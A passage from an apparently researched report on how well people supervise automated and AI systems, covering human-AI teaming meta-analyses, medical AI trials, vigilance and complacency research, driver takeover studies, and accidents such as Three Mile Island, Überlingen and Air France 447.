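The results also depended on the kind of task. Tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, such as diagnosis, showed losses (g = −0.27), while tasks that involved creating something open-ended, such as text or an image, showed gains (g = 0.19). The gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be. Most safety-critical functions involve a choice among fixed options, such as whether to brake or to shut down. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

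In over 95 percent of the combinations behind the estimate of g = −0.23, a person in the loop made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the estimate should not be taken as the effect of keeping a supervisor in a cockpit or control room. That supervisor is on the loop, and has to notice that something is wrong with a running process, often within seconds and after hours in which nothing happened. Many of the participants were also students or online workers rather than trained operators. The baseline is demanding, because it is the better of person and machine as judged after the results are in, while a designer has to choose beforehand. Only three of the experiments divided a task in advance so that the person and the AI each did separate parts, which is how most engineers would design a control system. Those three tended towards a gain (g = 0.22), but they are far too few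 to support a conclusion.

The participants also had little chance to learn. A different group, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session with a median of 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether each answer was right. Only ten papers gave people such feedback in any condition. With feedback, the person and machine together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it they did somewhat worse (g = −0.17), though either figure could plausibly be zero.

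Explanations were associated with clear losses when people received no feedback (g = −0.31) and tended towards gains when they did (g = 0.30). People may need to see the outcomes of decisions before they can tell a good explanation from a merely persuasive one. The evidence is thin. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 effect sizes, and no study varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways.

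Even if feedback works, it is scarce in the functions where a supervisor matters most. If a machine errs once in 1,000 decisions, a supervisor would see only about 20 errors in 20,000 decisions, while the typical experiment has 30 trials. Some outcomes also stay hidden, since an operator who lets a needless shutdown go ahead may never find out that the plant was fine. Simulators can supply errors on demand, but trainees expect them. In three studies for which the re-analysts had trial-by-trial data, people did learn over time when they had informative signals, but they learned to side with the AI when it was better. This brings the pair closer to the machine's performance, but not necessarily above it.

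### A theorem about combining judgements

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that, with narrow exceptions, no rule for combining the person's and the machine's judgements is guaranteed to do no harm unless one knows more about how those judgements relate.

Peng and colleagues consider yes-or-no decisions in which each party states a probability. The probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of all the cases to which a party gives a 70 percent chance of danger, 70 percent are dangerous. A party on its own acts when its probability is above one half. A collaboration rule is any fixed way of turning the two probabilities into one decision, such as averaging them or following the more confident party. A rule is reliable if it is at least as accurate as the *less* accurate party in every possible setting. Peng and colleagues proved that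 even this low standard requires a rule to always follow the same party, except when another party is completely certain.

An invented set of 20 cases shows what goes wrong:

| Number of cases | Person's estimate of danger | Machine's estimate | Cases that were dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 9 | 40% | 40% | 4 |

The person and the machine are both calibrated. The person gives ten cases a 90 percent chance of danger, and nine of them are dangerous. The person gives the other ten a 40 percent chance, and four are dangerous. The same holds for the machine. Alone, each makes five errors: one needless action and four misses. Averaging their estimates gives 65 percent in the two disputed cases, which leads to action in both and six errors in total. Following the more confident party gives the same result.

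An estimate of 90 percent is reliable on average, but not when the other party disagrees. Someone who had kept a record of past disagreements would know this and act only when both parties' estimates were 90 percent. They would make four errors, fewer than either party alone.

Peng and colleagues identify two things that make collaboration work elsewhere. One is knowledge of how the parties' judgements relate to each other and to the true outcomes, as in that record of disagreements. The other is independence, which is why a jury's majority vote can be more accurate than a single juror's. Independence is hard to arrange between a person and a machine that look at the same sensor data, and the person's answer can also influence the machine's. In a randomised trial with 70 doctors, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, instructed an AI to analyse each case before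 it considered the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced its analysis anyway.

The exception for certainty suggests a modest role for a supervisor, who intervenes only to stop an obvious mistake. A remote operator who can see on camera that the "obstacle" is a plastic bag might qualify. However, the guarantee requires the supervisor to be truly certain, and 95 percent sure is not enough.

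The theorem covers the worst case, with every error counted equally, and does not show how often combinations fail in practice. A person and machine with a good record together in a given job may well keep doing better than either alone. But the proof undermines the common assumption that a human check can do no harm, so whoever proposes a check should have to show that it works in that job.

### Medical tests of all three arrangements

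Medicine provides some of the best comparisons because researchers can give the same scans to a person, a machine and the two together, and later find out which was right. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) used scans from 360 men, 122 of whom had clinically significant cancer. Sixty-one readers from 17 countries each assessed 60 of the scans twice, once with an AI's findings and once without, at least four weeks apart.

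The main measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with cancer gets a higher suspicion score than one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect reader 1. Readers alone scored 0.882, readers with the AI 0.916, and the AI alone 0.947. The AI raised the share of cancers that readers detected from 94.3 to 96.8 percent, and the share of healthy patients they cleared from 46.7 to 50.1 percent. Both error rates fell, so assisted readers did better than unassisted ones whatever weights the two errors have in the loss formula. Readers with less experience gained about three times as much as experts.

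The result fits the pattern that people do better with help from a machine that outperforms them, but do not match it. It does not show that hospitals should remove the human reader, because the AI had already performed well on patients from the same project, 84 percent of the scans came from one manufacturer's machines, and the readers worked on an unfamiliar online system. The confidence intervals for the AI alone and for assisted readers also overlap slightly.

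In a smaller test, an AI reduced radiologists' false alarms but not their missed cases. The test concerned intussusception, in which part of a child's bowel slides into the next part and delay can be dangerous. According to *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists detected 49.7 percent of cases on X-rays and correctly cleared 77.1 percent of the other children. The AI alone scored 81.7 percent on both measures. With the AI's help, the radiologists cleared 93 percent but detected only 47.6 percent. They evidently used the AI to dismiss suspicions rather than to find cases they had overlooked.

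We can use the loss formula to choose between the last two. The AI alone has a hit rate 0.341 higher than the assisted radiologists, and a false-alarm rate 0.113 higher. If one X-rayed child in ten has the condition, the AI alone is better if a missed case is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, which it surely is if the false alarm leads only to an ultrasound scan. If one child in 100 has it, a missed case has to be more than about 33 times as bad, so it is less clear whether the AI alone is better.

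Other results favour the pair. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review, includes a study of X-rays for broken bones at several hospitals, in which radiologists with AI were 97.6 percent accurate and two AI products alone were 92.2 and 92.7 percent accurate. AI products for detecting fractures tend to do worse on subtle injuries, dislocations and fluid in a joint, so radiologists may be adding skill where the machine lacks it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors scored 75 percent without the AI and 82 to 85 percent with it, and the AI alone did not beat the pair by a statistically significant margin.

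Whether the person should stay in the loop therefore seems to depend on the particular machine and cases, and a designer cannot rely on the answer from a different task.

### Comparisons that mislead

These numbers are comparable only if the person and the machine faced the same cases, which is often untrue outside experiments. Suppose both err once in 1,000 easy cases and 20 times in 1,000 hard ones. If the machine takes only easy cases while the person takes an equal mix, the person will err 10.5 times in 1,000 and look about ten times worse, though the two are equally good. This happens whenever a system hands difficult situations to people or switches off in bad weather. The same problem makes crash rates for driverless and human-driven cars hard to compare.

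Even a comparison on identical cases can mislead if those cases differ from the ones met in service. A track test in which every run ends with an obstacle measures the hit rate but not the rate of false activations. In the prostate study, a third of the men had cancer. A hospital that scans men at lower risk would see a smaller share, so false alarms would make up more of its errors.

A good average can also hide rare severe errors. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI systems on 100 cases that family doctors and other generalists had referred to specialists for advice, along with 1,000 variants. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions for the harm that taking or omitting each one would cause. Depending on the model, the advice risked severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases. These figures are based on the specialists' ratings, not on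 actual injuries to patients. Giving no advice at all would have risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases.

More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. Omissions are hard for a supervisor to notice, because an incomplete answer looks much like a complete one. A doctor who catches most of the wrong drug doses may catch few of the missing tests, so a single value of c can greatly overstate how well a supervisor catches severe errors. Estimating c separately for severe errors would avoid this.

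The study also found that generalist doctors who could consult an AI did better than those who could not, but still scored below leading models working alone, largely because they left out good suggestions the AI had made. The doctors and the AI had complementary knowledge, so if the doctors had added every suggestion to their own plans, they would have beaten both their own scores and the AI's.

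Finally, a machine can look good because it is compared with people who are unlikely to do well. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RareLens*, tested an AI for rare diseases with 23 physicians and 1,287 cases. The AI alone and physicians using it both did better than unaided physicians. But most physicians seldom see any one rare disease, and much of the expertise is in specialised centres. A physician who suspects a rare disease would normally refer the patient to such a centre, so the fairer comparison is with the specialists there, taking into account the time it takes to reach them.

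The machine should be compared with the best arrangement of people that an organisation could realistically run, which may include a second reader, better training or an earlier warning, such as Honeywell's runway alerts. If the machine outperforms only a tired person with poor instruments, improving the instruments may be safer and cheaper than removing the person.

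## How well people supervise automation

Whether a supervisor improves on the machine alone depends partly on c, the share of the machine's errors that the supervisor catches. Psychologists and engineers have studied this ability since the 1940s, usually by having people monitor a system that goes wrong.

### Why watching is harder than doing

People's attention fades when little happens. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could usefully watch a screen, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test, which he published in 1948. For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in one-second steps and had to press a key when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed about one jump in six in the first half hour and about one in four after that.

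Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, concluded from this line of research that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She inferred that automatic alarms should detect rare faults, but someone must then notice when an alarm fails.

People may stay attentive for longer than half an hour when they have more to look at than a clock face. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* studied people on real roads in cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. Compared with a strong control condition, the automation seemed to cause less fatigue than earlier research and online videos of sleeping drivers had suggested.

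People trust automation more as it becomes more reliable. If a machine errs once in 10,000 readings and each reading takes ten seconds to check, a supervisor must check for almost 28 hours, on average, to find one error. Most people would start skipping checks long before that. Human-factors researchers call this *complacency*, meaning that people check a reliable system too little. *Automation bias* is the related tendency to accept an automated system's output or actions despite contrary evidence.

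*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, describes experiments in which people sorted characters into letters and numbers and could hand the sorting to a computer. When the computer began to fail, a third of the pilots who took part kept using it throughout. People can also trust a machine too little. Only 35 percent of the students in these experiments used the computer under normal conditions, and 50 percent under heavy workload. Personality also plays a part. In another experiment with 40 students, those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire monitored an automated system less well than the rest.

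People also get less feedback when they watch a process than when they control it by hand. Each manual correction shows them how the process responds, while a person who watches sees only the results, which the automation may hide. For example, if a tank springs a slow leak, an automatic controller that holds the level steady will open the inlet valve a little further each hour. The displayed level stays the same until the valve is fully open, and then it drops. By then the operator has lost hours in which to act.

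Operators lose skills they don't use. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Someone who has only watched for years may control the process like a novice when they take over, and may then be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also forget what they know about the plant, because people recall best what they use often. Operators usually take over because the process is behaving abnormally, so a takeover demands more skill than ordinary control.

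These effects all grow as the machine becomes more reliable, because frequent failures keep a supervisor alert and practised. The supervisor of a system that fails once every ten years may never have seen it fail.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge uses these difficulties to criticize how designers think. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. They also ask the operator to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than a person. If the computer weighs more information, faster and by more exact rules, the operator cannot verify in real time that it is following those rules. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and may have no good standard for that. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". Another irony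 is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need help, may need the most spending on training.

The obvious remedies have drawbacks. Operators who must log readings can write down the numbers without taking them in. Staging extra computer failures might keep them alert but would teach them to distrust the computer. Slowing the computer to a pace that people can follow gives up some of its advantage. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. But a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than set responses.

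Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, in her view they should not build the plant.

The paper is mostly an argument from experience in process industries such as chemicals, and has no new measurements. One anecdote suggests that operators do not always come to trust automation passively. Managers at one automated plant had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

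### What happens when the automation breaks down

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem with a navigation task. A computer helped people make decisions, with more authority in some conditions than in others, then failed and left them to decide alone. After the failure, people who had worked with automation decided more slowly, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. The loss of situation awareness was smaller when people had kept some control over the decisions. Participants seem to have perceived the facts well enough but understood them less fully. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the shift from actively working on a problem to passively following the computer's solution.

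In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues pooled 18 experiments of this kind, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by score, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if every step up in automation brought a higher score, −1 if every step brought a lower one, and near 0 if there was no consistent pattern.

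| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but make people worse at recovering when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. Situation awareness declined with more automation in five experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two.

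The effect looked strongest where automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing the action for them. The team reported a correlation of −0.90 between automation and performance after a breakdown for six experiments that spanned this change. However, only two of the six seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. The idea is plausible, since people who choose actions themselves have to keep thinking about the situation, but two experiments are little evidence for a design rule.

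The pooled figures also can't be used to predict how many more errors a given system will produce, because the method records whether a difference was statistically significant but not how large it was. Nearly all participants were novices at the task, and only three experiments used experts. The breakdowns were complete, so participants did not have to notice that something was wrong. Supervisors of real systems also have to notice the problem, so these experiments probably understate how hard supervision is.

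### Drivers who see the danger and do not act

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three experiments with 106 drivers on a track near Gothenburg, in which researchers from Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology tested detection and recovery together. In two of the experiments, 76 people spent half an hour in a car that seemed to drive itself almost perfectly as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h, with a safety driver in the back seat. The researchers had told participants to supervise the whole time and explained that the system might not handle objects in the lane.

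Then the car ahead swerved, revealing a garbage bag or a stationary dummy car about 60 metres ahead. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. At 70 km/h, a driver who braked after 1.5 seconds would need about 53 metres to stop, so an alert driver could avoid the object by braking or steering, but only narrowly.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28 percent, hit the object while looking at it. Almost all of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. In Endsley's terms, they had perceived the object but wrongly projected what would happen next.

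*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) used the videos to time when each driver showed surprise, gripped the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers who crashed were generally later at every step, and some never touched the wheel. Requiring 30 of the 76 drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how drivers responded. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but they rated their trust after the event, when they knew the outcome.

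The experiment shows that drivers can fail to supervise automation even when they have been instructed, have their hands on the wheel and are watching the road. Its 28 percent figure is not a crash rate for public roads. Drivers may relax on a closed track with test staff in the car, and each of them met only one failure, after a period of nearly faultless automated driving.

Outside such staged emergencies, drivers often take their eyes off the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. When the car controlled steering and speed, drivers looked away from the road more and did more unrelated tasks, such as texting. Their mental workload did not change significantly. These results count against the common hope that automation frees mental capacity that drivers then use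 to look for hazards.

Drivers may also be poor judges of their own readiness. In a simulator study at Macquarie University in Sydney, people drove about six kilometres with and without automation. According to *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025), an article published by the university, they rated their situation awareness higher with the automation on, yet travelled further before reacting to hazards. This was true both of hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and of surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. The article does not give the number of participants or the size of the delay. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, another simulator study, also found that supervising drivers began to respond later than manual drivers and had less time left before a collision.

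### How long it takes to regain awareness

People who have stopped paying attention need time to rebuild a picture of the situation. In *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, Lu (2020) measured how long this takes. Thirty-four people watched traffic clips lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, then reconstructed the scene by placing cars on a plan of the road and indicating each car's speed relative to their own. They judged the number of cars more accurately after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds.

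People can know where the cars are and still make a bad decision. In a second experiment, 32 people watched similar clips, some of which showed a car ahead slowing to a stop in their lane. They chose between braking, swerving left, swerving right and doing nothing. With nine seconds to watch a dangerous scene, they chose correctly only 75 percent of the time. With one second, they focused so much on the car ahead that they did not check the mirror.

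These participants were sitting at a screen and knew that a question was coming, so a driver looking up from a phone might do worse, though one who had been half watching the road might do better. Either way, several seconds is longer than the three seconds or so that the drivers on the Volvo track had.

Studies of takeover can give a false impression of how quickly drivers regain control. Lu cites experiments in which drivers took over within about a second of a warning, but a driver can grab the wheel before understanding the situation. The first touch of the wheel is therefore a poor sign that the driver is ready to control the car.

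Warning people earlier seems to help. In Lu's last experiment, 41 drivers in a simulator approached pedestrian crossings in a car that drove itself. In one condition, they received a request to watch the road 12 seconds before the crossing, and a request to take over, five seconds before a potential collision, only if pedestrians actually crossed. In the other, they received only the takeover request. With the early request, drivers looked at the road sooner, handled the takeover better, and reported lower workload and higher trust. The method depends on the car's ability to predict where hazards are likely, which is easy for a crossing on a map but harder for a garbage bag in the lane.

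### Whether skill fades

Bainbridge feared that the first supervisors of automated plants relied on skills they had learned from manual control, which their successors would never acquire. Testing this requires switching the automation off after people have become used to it, as two recent medical studies have done.

In AI-assisted colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera while an AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study of 19 endoscopists (Budzyń et al., 2025). Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795). After they had become used to the AI, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without it (145 of 648).

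That is six fewer patients per hundred. By rough arithmetic, the true difference could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.5 per hundred, allowing for chance. The larger doubt is whether the AI caused the decrease, because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a different mix of patients. Sánchez describes the result as a signal that needs confirmation.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using an AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI, then with one, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3 percent at first, 26.7 percent with the AI and 27.2 percent afterwards.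 For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. The less experienced group's rise with the AI was statistically significant, but their rate in the third period did not differ from the first after adjustment for patients' characteristics.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. They had also used the AI for only about 180 examinations each, which may be too few for reliance on it to erode their skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a smaller Polish study of six endoscopists, even linked early training with AI to better quality measures in later examinations. Loss of skill is therefore plausible but unproven in colonoscopy, and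 it may depend on whether people use the AI to learn or let it do the looking for them.

A loss of this kind would not by itself justify removing the AI. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, the AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent, a far larger change than the possible loss. The loss matters if the hospital relies on doctors to work without the AI when it fails, or to find what it misses. That hospital has to either pay for doctors to practise these skills or stop relying on them as a backup.

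### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

The strongest challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from Jamieson and Skraaning, who looked for it in a realistic simulator of a nuclear control room. Eight crews of three experienced operators worked through four scenarios in which a valve had stuck open. Each scenario automated the crew's checklist to a different degree. The crews did not handle the fault worse when the checklist was more automated.

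Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments on simple tasks can predict performance in a complex plant. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind rather than degree, so researchers should study complex systems directly and derive design principles from the results.

Endsley replied that the study could not have found the effect even if it existed. Eight crews provided only eight measurements at each level of automation, too few to detect a moderate difference. After the first stuck valve, the crews probably expected another. The researchers assessed awareness with an unvalidated questionnaire at the end of each scenario, when the crew might already have worked out what had happened. The crews had no other task competing for their attention, and the display may have shown unusually clearly what the automation was doing. Endsley added that the effect is probabilistic, so a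 few studies that do not find it cannot refute it.

Most of these criticisms seem right, but some also apply to Endsley's own evidence. Critics had cited three experiments against the effect. Endsley counts them as support because their results leaned in the expected direction. Chance could easily explain those results (p-values from 0.07 to 0.16), and two of the three experiments had very few participants, so none of them should count for either side. Endsley also cites the long record of aircraft accidents involving automation. This record shows that experienced crews do lose track of what the automation is doing, but it leaves out the flights on which supervision worked.

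In controlled experiments, more automation tends to make people worse at recovering when it fails, as Endsley and others argue, and test-track results suggest that this matters outside the laboratory. But as Jamieson and Skraaning point out, nobody knows how large the effect is for a trained crew with good displays. The general finding gives an assessor reason to be suspicious about a particular plant, aircraft or vehicle, but the assessor still needs to measure how well people supervise that system.

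### Measuring supervision in a given system

The most informative test is a failure that the supervisor does not expect. The assessor makes the automation fail, in a simulator or with a safety driver ready to take over, and records whether the supervisor notices, acts and acts correctly. Some faults should be subtle, such as a drifting sensor, because a complete breakdown is easier to notice. The same sessions should include long stretches in which the automation works, so that the assessor can count needless interventions. The results give estimates of c and of w, the share of correct actions that the supervisor wrongly overrides.

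Each supervisor can be surprised only once, because after the first staged failure they will be looking for the next, as the nuclear crews may have been. The assessor therefore needs many supervisors who each meet one failure. If 30 supervisors all cope, the true rate of failure to cope could still be almost 10 percent (at 95 percent confidence). Showing that it is below 1 percent takes about 300 supervisors, all of whom cope. Even that result will probably overstate how well they would cope in service, because the staged failure comes within hours and the real one may come after years.

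Measures of situation awareness help to explain why a supervisor failed. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists three main methods used in aviation: freezing the simulation to ask questions, asking questions while the task continues, and having people rate their own awareness afterwards. Self-rating is the easiest to use, but the Macquarie result suggests that it can be misleading.

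Kaber and Endsley's experiment in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* is a good model for combining probes with failures. Thirty students removed moving targets from a display with ten degrees of computer help. In two of the ten-minute trials, control returned to them three times without notice, for a minute each time. In two others, the screen froze three times at random moments and they answered questions about what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next. Because the failures and questions were in separate trials, the questions could not remind people to pay attention just before a failure.

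When people must take over within a time budget, the slowest responses matter more than the average. Suppose that the budget is five seconds and that 20 supervisors face a failure. Eighteen take three seconds on average and none of them more than four, one takes nine seconds, and one never responds. The average among those who responded is 3.3 seconds, well within the budget, but two of the 20 did not respond in time. An assessor should report the share who acted correctly within the time budget, and count people who never responded as failures instead of leaving them out.

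The assessor can then repeat the test with different groups to see whether training or attention monitoring changes the results. Explaining the system's limits may not be enough, since 60 of the 76 Volvo drivers had received detailed classroom teaching about them. Letting trainees experience failures may work better. Onnasch and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which this changed how people used an automated aid, but none of the 18 experiments they pooled had tried it. Any gain also needs retesting some months later, because the effect of practice wears off.

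Attention monitoring has the same problem. Reminders kept the Volvo drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, so the system would have passed a test that measured only eyes and hands, even though some of the drivers crashed. However, 70 percent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour, so a monitor might identify a supervisor who is losing attention in time to stop the car or hand the job to someone else. If neither training nor monitoring raises the share of failures caught within the time budget, the assessor should calculate the system's risk as though there were no supervisor.

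## What accidents show about sharing control

Supervisors may suspect a test when a failure is staged, but accident investigators study real failures, often with recordings that time each event to the second. They can work out who held control at each moment and what that person could have known. They can also estimate what would have happened if the same machine had run with nobody able to intervene, or if the same people had worked without it.

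### Overriding a machine that was right

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when pumps that helped carry heat away from the reactor stopped working. Pressure rose, and within three seconds a relief valve opened to let steam out. Five seconds later the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it.

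Two minutes into the accident, falling pressure triggered the emergency cooling pumps, which began forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. Less than three minutes later, the operators turned one pump off and throttled the flow from the other.

They did this because they thought the reactor had too much water. A light on the control panel had gone out when the relief valve received its signal to close, so they assumed the valve had closed. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor itself, so the operators went by the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser, which was rising because steam forming elsewhere pushed water into it. They had learned in training never to let that tank fill. Somebody closed a second valve behind the stuck one after two hours and 22 minutes. By then much of the core was out of the water, and about half of it melted.

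The presidential commission on the accident concluded that it would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on in the early stages. Taking that one function away from them for the first half hour would therefore probably have saved the reactor. Making the pumps manual would not have helped, since a crew that believed the reactor was too full would hardly have started them. The plant still needed its operators to find the leak and close the second valve.

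The 30-minute convention in nuclear design allows for operators failing to do anything useful, but not for harmful actions like the one these operators took. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission soon told plants of this design to keep the emergency pumps running for at least 20 minutes, and until the water was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point. Operators could still stop the pumps, but only after checking how far the water was below boiling, which would have revealed the mistake.

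At Überlingen in southern Germany, a person and a machine gave opposite instructions, and either instruction would have worked alone. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, which detects other aircraft from their radio signals. If a collision threatens, it alerts both crews, then advises one to climb and the other to descend. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

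| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain starts to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not hear |
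| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard die |

The pilots held the controls throughout, but nobody had all the relevant information. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens with separate radio frequencies while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had put the radar into a backup mode, which removed the visual conflict alert, and had disconnected the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone. The Zurich controller saw the Tupolev begin its descent, thought the problem was solved and turned to a late arrival on the other screen. His radar display refreshed only every 12 seconds, and he did not know what TCAS had advised.

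In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out twice that TCAS was advising a climb, but the instructor in command followed the controller's instruction instead. The airline's manual ranked air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions, and the BFU thinks the instructor may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite advice.

The collision happened because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, indicated that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed the first TCAS advice. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted.

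In such a conflict, following TCAS is the better choice because it coordinates the two aircraft and has fresher data than the controller. The rules of the time did not make this clear. Documents from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) left pilots free to use their best judgement, while a note in a technical annex warned them against manoeuvring contrary to TCAS advice. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had already nearly collided after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. In November 2003, ICAO changed its procedures to require pilots to follow TCAS advice even if it contradicts a controller, unless that would endanger the aircraft.

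Crews do not always follow the rules. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* covers an incident in June 2011 in which a Germanwings Airbus and a small business jet came dangerously close over Switzerland. According to a summary that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, one crew followed TCAS at first, then switched to the controller's instructions. The aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally.

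Airbus went further and let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, first on the A380 in 2009 and later on other models. The first alert arms the function. If advice to climb or descend comes next, the autopilot changes the aircraft's vertical speed to follow it, then levels off once the danger has passed. If the autopilot is off, the display guides the pilot through the same manoeuvre. The pilot can disconnect the autopilot at any time.

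Letting the autopilot follow TCAS advice moves the pilot from in the loop to on the loop. TCAS allows a pilot up to five seconds to react to the first advice, and the autopilot removes that delay as well as the risk of pulling too hard or the wrong way. It also makes following the advice the default, so the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen would have had to switch the autopilot off to keep descending. They might still have done so, since they had already disconnected part of the autopilot to obey the controller.

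Later versions of TCAS can also reverse their advice when one crew does the opposite of what it was told. A change of this kind, proposed before the accident, would have reversed the advice during the descent, and the BFU reports that this would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed the new advice.

### Handing control to someone who is not ready

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the Airbus A330's flight control system then responded as its designers had intended. It rejected the speed data, disengaged the autopilot and the automatic throttle, and switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres.

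When the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 disengaged, the copilot who took over pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed almost 3,000 feet and lost speed, and in less than a minute it was outside the range of conditions in which it could fly normally. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disengaged, but nobody recognised the stall in time. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the handover, and all 228 people aboard died.

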